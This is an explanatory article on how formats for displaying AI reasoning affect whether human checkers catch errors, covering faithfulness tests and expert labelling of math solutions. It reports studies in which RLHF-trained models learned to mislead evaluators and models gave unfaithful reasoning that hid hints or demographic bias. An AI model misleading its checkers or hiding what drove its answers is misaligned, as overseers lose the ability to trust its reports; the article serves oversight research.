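# Subquestion trees, prose chains of thought and other ways of showing AI reasoning to the people who check it

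## The four formats, and what counts as catching a mistake

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can show its reasoning along with its answer. The reasoning is usually written as prose that ends in a conclusion. Developers have also built displays that split the reasoning into smaller questions, put source passages beside the answer, or hide the detail until a reader opens it. An evaluator must decide from the display whether the answer is right. The evaluator may be a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, a paid rater, or sometimes a second model. Wrong conclusions are easier to miss in some displays than in others, and which displays those are depends partly on the kind of mistake.

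Evaluators often have to judge answers that they could not easily have produced. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, most of the work coming from an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), it withdrew three of them a day later because a sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. Most people who have done school algebra can recognise a sign error once it is pointed out, but finding one in a research paper is much harder. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) recalls a senior colleague who could make no sense of the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean,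 a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), while the others depend on human readers.

Evaluators also supply the feedback that trains these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, build an automatic scorer that imitates those judgments, and train the model to score well on it. If people miss certain mistakes, the training can reward those mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), giving people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering set-up,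 from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programs. The answers had barely improved. The two models tested were small even for 2024, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making the most of limited human oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues were concerned with overseeing systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The paper finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

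### One sum in four formats

In an invented example, a town's transport report contains two sentences: "The town has 12 buses, 3 of which run only at weekends. Each bus in service makes 9 trips a day with 40 passengers." The question is how many passengers travel on a weekday. Nine buses run, each makes 9 trips, and each trip carries 40 people, so the answer is 9 × 9 × 40 = 3,240.

Suppose an AI system gets this wrong in one of two ways. In version A, it uses the right number of buses but makes an arithmetic error and gets 3,420. In version B, it wrongly includes the weekend buses but multiplies correctly, computing 12 × 9 × 40 = 4,320.

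**Prose chain of thought** is step-by-step reasoning written as one continuous text that ends in the answer. Version A might read: "Of the 12 buses, 3 run only at weekends, so 9 run on a weekday. Each makes 9 trips, which gives 81 trips. At 40 passengers a trip, that comes to 3,420 passengers." Anyone who redoes 81 × 40 will find the slip in the last sentence. Version B might read: "The town has 12 buses. Each bus in service makes 9 trips a day, which gives 108 trips. At 40 passengers a trip, 4,320 passengers travel on a weekday." The second sentence wrongly counts all 12 buses as in service, but it reads smoothly, and an evaluator who has forgotten the weekend buses has little reason to question it.

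**A subquestion tree** shows the reasoning as separate subquestions, each with its own answer, which combine into the answer to the main question. A plain list is the simplest case. In a deeper tree the question about weekday buses would have two more beneath it, one about the size of the fleet and one about the weekend buses. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a close relative, self-contained steps with cross-references between those that depend on one another, so that a user can check one step without holding the whole solution in mind. The bus sum looks like this:

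| Version A: subquestion | Answer | Version B: subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many buses run on a weekday? | 12 − 3 = 9 | How many buses does the town have? | 12 |
| How many trips do 9 buses make in a day? | 9 × 9 = 81 | How many trips does a bus in service make in a day? | 9 |
| How many passengers do 81 trips carry? | 81 × 40 = 3,420 | How many passengers ride on each trip? | 40 |
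| **Main answer** | **3,420** | **Main answer** | **12 × 9 × 40 = 4,320** |

In version A, an evaluator can see that the third row is wrong without reading the other two. In version B, all three rows are right, but the answer is wrong because a question is missing. An evaluator who checks the rows one at a time will mark them all correct. To notice the missing question, she has to ask whether those three facts are enough to give a weekday figure.

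**Cited evidence** means source passages that support the answer, with or without the model's own reasoning. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, treats passages and written explanations as two separate kinds of help. Suppose the evaluator sees only the two sentences from the report and the number. For version A, she has to do the calculation herself to find that 3,420 is wrong, and she still can't point to a faulty step because the display contains no steps. Version B's mistake is easier to notice here than in the other formats, because the words "3 of which run only at weekends" appear beside the answer. But if the system cuts the first sentence off after "12 buses", the evidence agrees with 4,320.

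**An expandable view** shows a summary first and opens the steps beneath it on request. *ReTrace* (2025) describes one for long reasoning texts, and the Hippo interface in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) lays reasoning out as a tree that the user can collapse and edit. In the bus example, the first screen might show the total and three closed headings: buses, trips and passengers. The evaluator misses the mistake in version A if she opens the first two and runs out of time before the third. In version B, she can open all three and find only true statements. Anyone who remembers the weekend buses can spot that version's mistake without opening a heading if the summary reads "12 buses × 9 trips × 40 passengers", but not if it gives only the total.

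These formats can overlap. For example, a designer could give every branch of an expandable tree its own source passage. A fair comparison between formats needs to change the display and leave the reasoning alone. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, presenting the same worked solutions as plain prose, highlighted steps, pseudo-code and a diagram.

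### Counting catches and false alarms

To say that one format beats another, somebody has to count. Imagine an evaluator who reviews 100 answers, of which 90 are wrong.

| | She flags it | She accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Right answers | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Her sensitivity is the share of flawed answers that she flags, 72 of 90, or 80%. Her false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that she flags, 2 of 10, or 20%. To localize an error, she must also name the step where it lies. If she names the right step for 54 of her 72 catches, she has localized 75% of the errors she caught and 60% of all errors, and a study has to state which figure it reports. Localization separates people who found the mistake from people who only suspected that the answer was wrong. It works well for version A, but for version B the scoring key must accept "a question is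 missing" or "the combination is wrong" as a location. Otherwise, an evaluator who has understood the mistake exactly will get no credit.

Terms vary between papers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the "false positive rate" is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which is 100% minus sensitivity, not the rate of false alarms. In the table's terms, their evaluators' sensitivity fell from 59.0% to 34.9% in the first question-answering set-up.

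Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can badly mislead. The evaluator in the table is right 80 times in 100, but somebody who flags every answer without reading any is right 90 times. The proportions are realistic, since Zhou and colleagues drew on a pool of 450 explanations with an error and 50 without. Accuracy can also mislead when most answers are right. If 95 answers in 100 are correct, accepting everything gives 95% accuracy and a sensitivity of zero.

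Signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed in the early 1950s, offers a way round this. Each answer leaves the evaluator with some impression of how suspect it is. Flawed answers look more suspect on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and she flags whatever falls above a threshold of her own. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, gives the formula:

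d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is sensitivity as defined above, though Anderson, like many psychologists, uses "sensitivity" to mean d′. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the evaluator in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. A d′ of zero would mean that she flags right and wrong answers at the same rate, so she cannot tell them apart.

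The subtraction cancels out the threshold, so simply flagging more gives no advantage. Anderson illustrates this with two invented listeners, a spiritualist and a skeptic, who listen for faint voices in radio noise. The spiritualist detects 92% of the real voices and the skeptic 58%, but the spiritualist also hears voices in 48% of the clips that contain none, compared with 9% for the skeptic. Their d′ values are 1.46 and 1.54, so the skeptic is, if anything, the slightly better detector.

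When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, its z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common remedy, which adds half to the count and one to the total before dividing. For the person who flags all 100 answers, this gives rates of 90.5/91 and 10.5/11 and a d′ of about 0.85, even though that person read nothing. The d′ is above zero only because there are 90 wrong answers and 10 right ones. With 50 of each, it would be zero. Studies with unequal numbers of wrong and right answers should therefore publish the two raw rates next to any d′.

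### Why an evaluator misses an error

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, took this signal-detection view of people who supervise AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on it and argue that monitoring works only if the relevant cue is available and the person notices it and interprets it correctly. Version B can fail at any of these points. The display may cut off the words about weekend buses. If the words are there, the evaluator may overlook them, or she may read them without realizing that they change the number of buses on a weekday. A better format can restore the missing words and make them harder to overlook, but it does less to help her interpret them.

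Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI answer when one could have judged better, so not every missed error counts. Someone who can multiply 81 by 40 but accepts version A has over-relied. A reader who misses the sign error in an OpenAI manuscript because she lacks the mathematics to follow it has a different problem, and telling her to be more careful won't fix it. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to know how well the same people, or comparable ones, do without the AI's answer.

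Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The paper points out that people who accept everything from a very accurate system will get good results but are only complying. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts this in signal-detection terms. When the AI is more accurate than the person, being generally willing to accept its advice improves the combined result, even if the person can hardly tell good advice from bad. Good team results are therefore weak evidence that a display helped anyone find mistakes.

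### Wrong answer, wrong reasoning, unfaithful reasoning

A system can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose it subtracts 3 from 12 and gets 8, then multiplies 8 by 9 and gets 81. The two errors cancel, and it arrives at the correct answer, 3,240. An evaluator who flags this has raised a false alarm if the experiment scores answers, but has caught a mistake if it scores reasoning, so the experimenters must decide which to score before they start.

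*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes real models reaching right answers through skipped steps, unjustified assumptions, miscalculations and misread notation. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a test on 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. Stronger models from 2025 did the same, GPT-5 in 4 of 29 cases and o4-mini in 12 of 25. Because the questions were selected for this failure, these rates don't show how often it happens on ordinary questions.

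A model can also display correct reasoning that supports a correct answer but didn't produce it. For example, a model that had come across the total elsewhere could print 3,240 and then write out a correct multiplication. Faithfulness is the degree to which displayed reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of unfaithful reasoning in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. In biased reasoning, the model is influenced by something it doesn't mention, such as a user's remark that the total must be 4,320. In ignored reasoning, the answer stays the same whatever the steps contain, which researchers test by cutting or corrupting the steps. An evaluator who has only the finished display cannot run that test. She can check whether the multiplication supports the answer, and may reasonably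 accept 3,240 on that basis, but she has not learned how the model will handle the next town.

A related gap has appeared in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, together with a machine-checked Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, in which case the Lean proof covers one and the paper presents the other.

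## How each format is produced, and what a reader may infer from it

Hansen's team found the mismatch because it had two texts to compare, a Lean proof and a paper. An evaluator usually has only one display of the reasoning, and displays that look the same can come from different procedures. The procedure determines what could have influenced the steps, and she cannot work that out from the steps alone.

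### Four procedures

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text the model already has, called its context. To produce a chain of thought in one pass, a developer gives the model a question and tells it to think step by step. The model then writes its steps and its answer in the same context. If a user adds "I think it's 4,320" to the bus question from the previous section, that remark stays in the context while the model writes every sentence, so it can affect which buses the model counts even if the steps never mention it.

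Decomposition within one context changes little besides the form of the text. The model writes a subquestion, answers it immediately, and repeats this until it produces a marker that it has finished. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this chain-of-thought decomposition. The user's remark stays in the context throughout.

Factored decomposition moves the subquestions out of that shared context. In the version that Radhakrishnan and colleagues built, it works like this:

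1. The model reads the whole question and writes a list of subquestions. A later one may refer to the answer to an earlier one, as in "How many trips do [answer 1] buses make at 9 trips each?"
2. Each subquestion that needs no earlier answer goes into a new context. There the model sees only that subquestion, some general instructions and a few worked examples, and it writes an answer.
3. The answers go back to the first context, where the model updates its list by filling in values and dropping or rewriting questions. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model signals that it has what it needs.
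4. The model receives the original question again, together with all the subquestions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

A subquestion has to include the facts needed to answer it, because the model sees nothing else when it answers. For example, the model can't answer "How many buses run on a weekday?" unless the subquestion also includes "A town has 12 buses, 3 of which run only at weekends." The model in the 2023 experiment sometimes left out necessary facts, and then asked the same unanswerable question again.

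The separation also protects only the step in which the model answers the subquestions. The model sees the original question, with any remark from the user, both when it chooses the subquestions and when it combines the answers. Factored decomposition could produce version B of the bus sum unchanged, because no context would receive the missing question about weekend buses. Models sometimes write faulty lists of subquestions. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) inspected 120 lists written by one large open model and judged 103 to be consistent with the original question and its reasoning structure.

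In the fourth procedure, a model writes ordinary prose and a second model then rearranges it into subquestions. The tree keeps the prose's faults. If the first model counts 12 buses in service, the tree will contain a 12, and if the first model leaves out the weekend buses, the second has no sentence to turn into a row for them. A hint that influenced the prose also influences the tree, because the first model could see the full question while writing every step. Rearranging can also add faults. The second model might correct 81 × 40 without noting the change, leaving a last row that contradicts the answer above it, or it might link two steps that were not linked in the prose.

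A rearranged tree can still help a reader, because "How many buses run on a weekday? 12" is easier to question than the same number in the middle of a sentence. But that help comes from the layout, as it would in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

The finished trees can be impossible to tell apart. Radhakrishnan and colleagues print a sample from each of their two decomposition methods for the question of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In both samples the model asks, in the same words, when The Shins formed (1996) and when Paramore formed (2004), though one sample came from a single context and the other from separate contexts. An evaluator can't know which is which unless the developer tells her, so a designer who uses factored decomposition should label it.

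### The 2023 experiment

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut in which the prompt affects the answer directly, not only through the written steps. Researchers usually look for this shortcut by changing the steps or the prompt.

The argument that decomposition makes reasoning more faithful goes back to Radhakrishnan and colleagues. They gave one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. Questions from StrategyQA and HotpotQA (yes-or-no questions only) require several facts or steps. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

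In the truncation test, the model answers with none of its reasoning steps, then with only the first, then with the first two, and so on. A model that reaches the same answer from the first few steps as from all of them is not making much use of the rest. The score is the area between the 100% line and the curve showing the percentage of answers that are unchanged at each cutoff, so a higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning.

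In the corruption test, the same model inserted a mistake into one step of the reasoning and rewrote everything after it. The altered reasoning then replaced the original, and the test checked whether the answer changed. This was done for three randomly chosen steps in each sample.

Two further tests introduced a bias. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other, the correct choice in every worked example in the prompt was "A". The researchers treated a drop in accuracy as a sign of unfaithfulness, because neither the suggestion nor the pattern appeared in the reasoning they read.

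| Measure, averaged over the four tests | Prose chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed after corruption | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change, user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change, every example answered "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
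| Average of the two bias tests | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

The figures measure how one model's answers depended on its own text and prompt. No human evaluators took part, so the figures don't show whether a person reading a factored tree would catch more mistakes.

Factored decomposition did best on every faithfulness measure. It was 4.2 points less accurate than prose chains of thought, but 2.1 points more accurate than the same model answering directly after seeing worked examples. The researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain in the "A" test to noise.

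Decomposition in one context is harder to rank. Answers changed about three times as often after corruption as they did with prose, but the truncation score was nearly the same, and a user's wrong suggestion did more damage than it did with prose. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts protected against the suggestion, but just writing the reasoning as subquestions did not. The researchers rank single-context decomposition above prose overall by averaging the measures on a common scale, and they make no claim about which measure matters most. A designer worried mainly about hidden hints would rank it below prose.

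In an appendix, the researchers describe another bias test that seemed to favour factored decomposition. The user claimed to hold an opinion and then asked a related question. A model unaffected by the opinion would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition and 4.7% with prose. The researchers do not count this as a gain in faithfulness. The model often wrote that it was fitting its answer to the user, so the influence was not hidden. Factored decomposition probably scored better because its subquestions did not convey who the user was.

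There are also two reasons to be careful with the corruption scores. First, the model could answer 79.7% of the questions correctly without writing any reasoning, so it may have already known an answer that survived a corrupted step. This matters less when comparing the three methods, because they were tested on the same questions. Second, the scores may depend on whether the reasoning states the final answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models finished solutions to school mathematics problems. Corrupting the last third of each solution cut one small model's accuracy from 97% to 21%, but only from 96% to 92% when Garcia first removed the closing line that stated the answer. The model had mostly been following that line. The effect faded in larger models and had almost gone at 32 billion parameters. Garcia did not test subquestions, but if the prose chains in the 2023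 experiment stated their conclusions more often than the lists did, that could explain part of the gap between 9.6% and 28.7%.

### What later work finds

A companion study from 2023, summarized in *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks it tested. Results have been less uniform since developers introduced reasoning models, which write a long step-by-step text before they answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that reinforcement learning which rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points, while accuracy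 held steady.

Even for a single model, measured faithfulness depends on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than comparable models without a reasoning mode, but that study used only hints that appealed to a user's opinion. Chen and colleagues planted hints in prompts in 2025 and found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints in 39% of the cases where it used them. A reader can infer little from such a percentage without knowing what the hints were and what counted as acknowledging them.

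Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of single steps. They stopped small Qwen3 models after each step of a mathematics solution and had them finish it 50 times. The share of runs that end in the original answer shows how settled the answer is at that point, and a step counts as consequential if it clearly shifts that share by more than a tenth. Few steps were consequential, only about 2% in the smallest model. In one geometry solution, two almost identical sentences propose looking for a mistake. The first changed nothing, but the second led to a sign error in the position of a point and raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Model judges given only the text were poor at identifying consequential steps.

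In the same study, 24% of the smallest model's solutions were more likely than not to end up correct from the first step. With its reasoning mode on, 61% were. For many questions, then, success was largely settled before the visible reasoning had made much progress. Du and colleagues also gave the model 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but only 15% of the responses contained a consequential step, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time.

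*MicroLens* (2026) gives an example, using a tool that estimates which word each of a model's internal layers points to as the model reads. On one question whose answer was Canberra, "Canberra" already ranked first at the question mark, before the model had written "Australia" in its reasoning. The model was small (Gemma-3-4B) and the question required only two facts, so the result doesn't show that a model could skip the written reasoning on a problem with twenty steps.

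No known study has repeated the 2023 comparison on reasoning models. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) still lists separately answered subproblems among the ways to improve faithfulness, but it reports no new test of them. It remains unknown whether separate contexts would make a current reasoning model more faithful, and how much they would reduce its accuracy.

### Can people tell which steps mattered?

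Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can recognise the important steps by reading closely, using 80 participants and 50 multiple-choice questions. They took reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school mathematics problems, and used another model to split them into sentences. They then chose a sentence, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and each time had the original model write the chosen sentence again with randomness switched off. If the new version clearly differed in meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

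Participants read a text up to a highlighted sentence and had to pick which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it. They also saw how the highlighted sentence would have begun without the influential one. They averaged 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%, and neither a technical background nor time spent on a question made a detectable difference. Participants did better on texts from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on those from Qwen3 (20.9%, which is below chance). On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right in only 40% of those cases.

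One question shows why the task is so hard. A shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The model works out that a pair costs $8 and eight pairs cost $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this doubt depended on the step that calculated the cheaper glass's $3 price, but it depended on the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model went straight to stating the total.

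Mathematical skill would not lead a reader to that answer, and the question has no bearing on whether $64 is correct. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how well people can check a solution, but it does show that they cannot reliably reconstruct, from the text alone, how one sentence led to another. It covers easy problems, two models and one direct influence at a time, and it can miss a sentence's influence when the same fact also appears elsewhere in the text. *State over Tokens* (2025), a follow-up by Levy and others, proposes treating the written steps as stored working material for the computation that happens to look like an explanation in English.

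### What a checker can conclude

A checker can confirm that eight pairs of glasses at $8 come to $64 without knowing what made the model write that. Even if the reasoning is unfaithful, the answer is right if the steps are true and together establish it.

Faithful reasoning can be wrong in any format. If a model mistakenly counts all 12 buses and reports doing so, its account is faithful to a mistake. The final answer depends more on the stated reasoning in a factored tree than in prose, as measured by the corruption test. A false subanswer is therefore a stronger warning that the final answer is wrong than a false sentence in prose, which the model may have ignored.

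Faithfulness matters more when the steps cannot settle the answer. Suppose a model recommends one of two job applicants and gives three true reasons, but someone else could give three true reasons for choosing the other. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues recount, that models wrote reasoning to justify answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias. A checker could verify every sentence of the recommendation and still not know whether the applicant's background decided it. To find out, someone with access to the model would have to change the background and run the question again.

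## Finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution

The steps of a mathematical solution can usually establish the answer, unlike the reasons for choosing between two job applicants, so an evaluator can check the solution in order. She checks each step against the problem and the earlier steps, and continues if it holds. At the first step that fails, she stops and identifies it. If every step holds, she accepts the solution.

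*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this procedure into a test for models. The checker gives the position of the earliest error, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. In one example, a model has to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. In step 0 it recalls that the cosine repeats every 360°, and in step 1 it subtracts 360° and gets 208°. In step 2 it replaces 208° with −28°, using the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs. In step 3 it correctly turns cos(−28°) into cos 28°. These steps lead toward 28, but the correct answer is 152. The right label is 2 because the first error is in step 2.

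### Why the first one

Step 3 is awkward to mark because its calculation is sound but uses a number that should not be there. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of steps that follow an error debatable, so they ask only for the earliest error.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) grades every step of a solution. It counts a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake, even when the step's own calculation is right. If a model writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, both steps count as wrong. A more lenient rule would fail only the first. The two rules give different numbers of wrong steps but identify the same first wrong step.

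A checker who stops at the first wrong step will miss errors when a solution contains several independent mistakes. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses expert referees' reports on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems. The referees found 24 errors in 13 of the proofs. Stopping at the first error in each would have recorded only 13, which is enough to reject the flawed proofs, but an author who wants to repair one needs to know about all its errors.

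### When careful readers name different steps

Two people can understand a mistake in the same way and still disagree about which step is wrong. This happens easily when a solution leaves something out, because no step contains the omission. Pandit and colleagues tell their annotators to mark the last step if the proof as a whole misses a case, since that step presents the proof as complete. If the gap is in the derivation of an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result. For example, if a model splits the real numbers into positive and negative but proves the positive case only for whole numbers, the wrong step is the one that concludes the positive case.

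The location of the first wrong step can also depend on the format. In version B of the bus sum, which counts the weekend buses, the first wrong step in the prose is the second sentence, but in the list of subquestions it is the final step, which combines the answers. An experimenter who compares the two formats needs a separate scoring key for each.

Papers also disagree about minor slips. Suppose a model remarks in step 1 that 12 buses make "two dozen", never uses the remark, and then makes version A's arithmetic error in step 3. Pandit and colleagues want annotators to document every error, "no matter how minor", which makes step 1 the first wrong step. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), annotators note small defects but continue to the first fatal error, which is in step 3.

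A model can also make an error and cancel it later, as in the bus sum that reached 3,240 through two slips. The first slip is still the first wrong step. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest set of olympiad-level problems. Not all of these were cancelled errors, since a step can also fail for lack of justification. The models that wrote the solutions date from 2024 or earlier.

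The hardest mistakes to locate are wrong plans that the writer carries out correctly. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, used the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. One student starts with an n whose square is a multiple of 3. On the next line the student writes "Then n = 3m", which is what had to be proved, and goes on to calculate that n² = 3(3m²). One reader will reject the second line because it assumes the conclusion, while another will say that the student has proved the converse (if n is a multiple of 3, so is n²) and that the fault is in the plan. *Pseudo-Formalization* deals with such cases by checking whether the proof addresses the assigned problem before checking it line by line, and a human evaluator could do the same.

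### How experts label the datasets

Researchers have built several collections of solutions in which people marked the errors, mostly to train or test automatic checkers. The records of their marking are also evidence of how hard it is for people to find errors.

PRM800K, a 2023 dataset by Lightman and colleagues, contains human judgments of the steps in one model's solutions to competition math problems. Many of the solutions stop at the first wrong step, and Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions in the test data that are suitable for the task of finding the error.

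BIG-Bench Mistake, from the same year, consists mostly of small logical puzzles. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) lists the dataset's five tasks as matching brackets, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, tracking objects that people swap, and sorting words. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that annotators saw the correct answer next to each solution and were warned that a solution with the right answer could still contain errors. The researchers also found that the first step in the standard worked examples for the arithmetic task was wrong. Every model solution had copied that step, so they deleted it before the annotators began, because it would otherwise have been the first wrong step every time.

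ProcessBench has the most informative agreement figures. It contains 3,400 solutions, and its annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination. Three of them labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions in all.

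| Source of the problems | Average steps in a flawed solution | First three experts agreed: flawed solutions | First three experts agreed: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement falls as the problems get harder. It is also much lower for flawed solutions, partly because experts who all reject a solution but point to different steps count as disagreeing, whereas experts who think a solution is correct have only one label to choose. Harder problems also have longer solutions, with more steps to choose from, so the decline from 66.7% to 47.8% reflects length as well as difficulty. The table covers only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. Every figure would be lower if it included the discarded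 ones, on which the experts never agreed.

At first, the experts hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, which slowed them down and made their labels worse, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even then, in a few cases (under 1%), the experts found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong. The researchers could notice those cases because they knew the right answers, but they had no similar way to notice an error that all the experts missed in a solution with a correct final answer.

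Newer datasets cover other subjects and harder mathematics. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers science and logic, three annotators with bachelor's degrees looked for the first wrong step. All three agreed on 72.0% to 92.1% of solutions, depending on the subject, and the researchers discarded about 15%. The agreement rates cover flawed and correct solutions together, and *LSR-Ben* kept solutions on which only two annotators agreed, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in ProcessBench, which look worse.

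Hard2Verify shows how much work grading takes when the problems are difficult. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by leading 2025 models to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and split them into 1,860 steps. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it another 63, and the longest took up to four hours. Each solution went through three rounds of review after the first grading. The annotators could use official solutions, the internet, mathematical software and language models.

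The annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* see several model-written assessments of each proof, including predictions of the first wrong step, and are told not to trust them by default. If two annotators have read the same prediction, their agreement could partly reflect that prediction. An ordinary evaluator may have neither a reference solution nor ninety minutes; participants in Wen and colleagues' experiment had at most ten minutes. It is reasonable to score such people against expert labels, but the labels are a poor predictor of how well they will do.

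### Students and mathematicians checking proofs

Research on mathematics teaching gives a better idea of unaided checking. Selden and Selden interviewed eight American undergraduates a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student judged four short arguments for the theorem about n² and 3. Only one of the arguments was a proof. The students gave verdicts at four points in an interview of about an hour. Between verdicts, the interviewer, who also taught their course, asked and answered questions but did not reveal which arguments were proofs.

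Students got 15 of the 32 judgments right at their first verdict and 26 (81%) at their last. The final score is less impressive than it looks, because a student who rejected every argument would have scored 75%. But the students were not just becoming more suspicious, since nobody rejected the valid proof at either point. They rejected the flawed arguments in 10 of 24 judgments (42%) at first and 18 of 24 (75%) at the end. Some of this rise reflects a change in the rules, since students could answer "unsure" at first but not at the end, and six of the 24 initial judgments of flawed arguments were "unsure".

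One student, KC, read aloud the argument that proves the converse and said, "I think that's a proof." The interviewer asked about her reasons, and KC talked about the wording for a while. She then stopped, sat silently for 30 seconds, and said that it was not a proof, because the writer had shown that m was a multiple of 3 but had not shown it for n. Selden and Selden do not think anything specific the interviewer did explains the change. With eight students and no comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of extra time, but it does suggest that readers can find much more than their first verdict shows.

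The students mostly caught local errors. Five of the eight noticed faulty notation such as n² = 9n² in one argument. Only two stated that another argument proved the converse, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves before judging. Someone who knows a correct solution can compare a wrong approach with it. ProcessBench's annotators similarly hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem.

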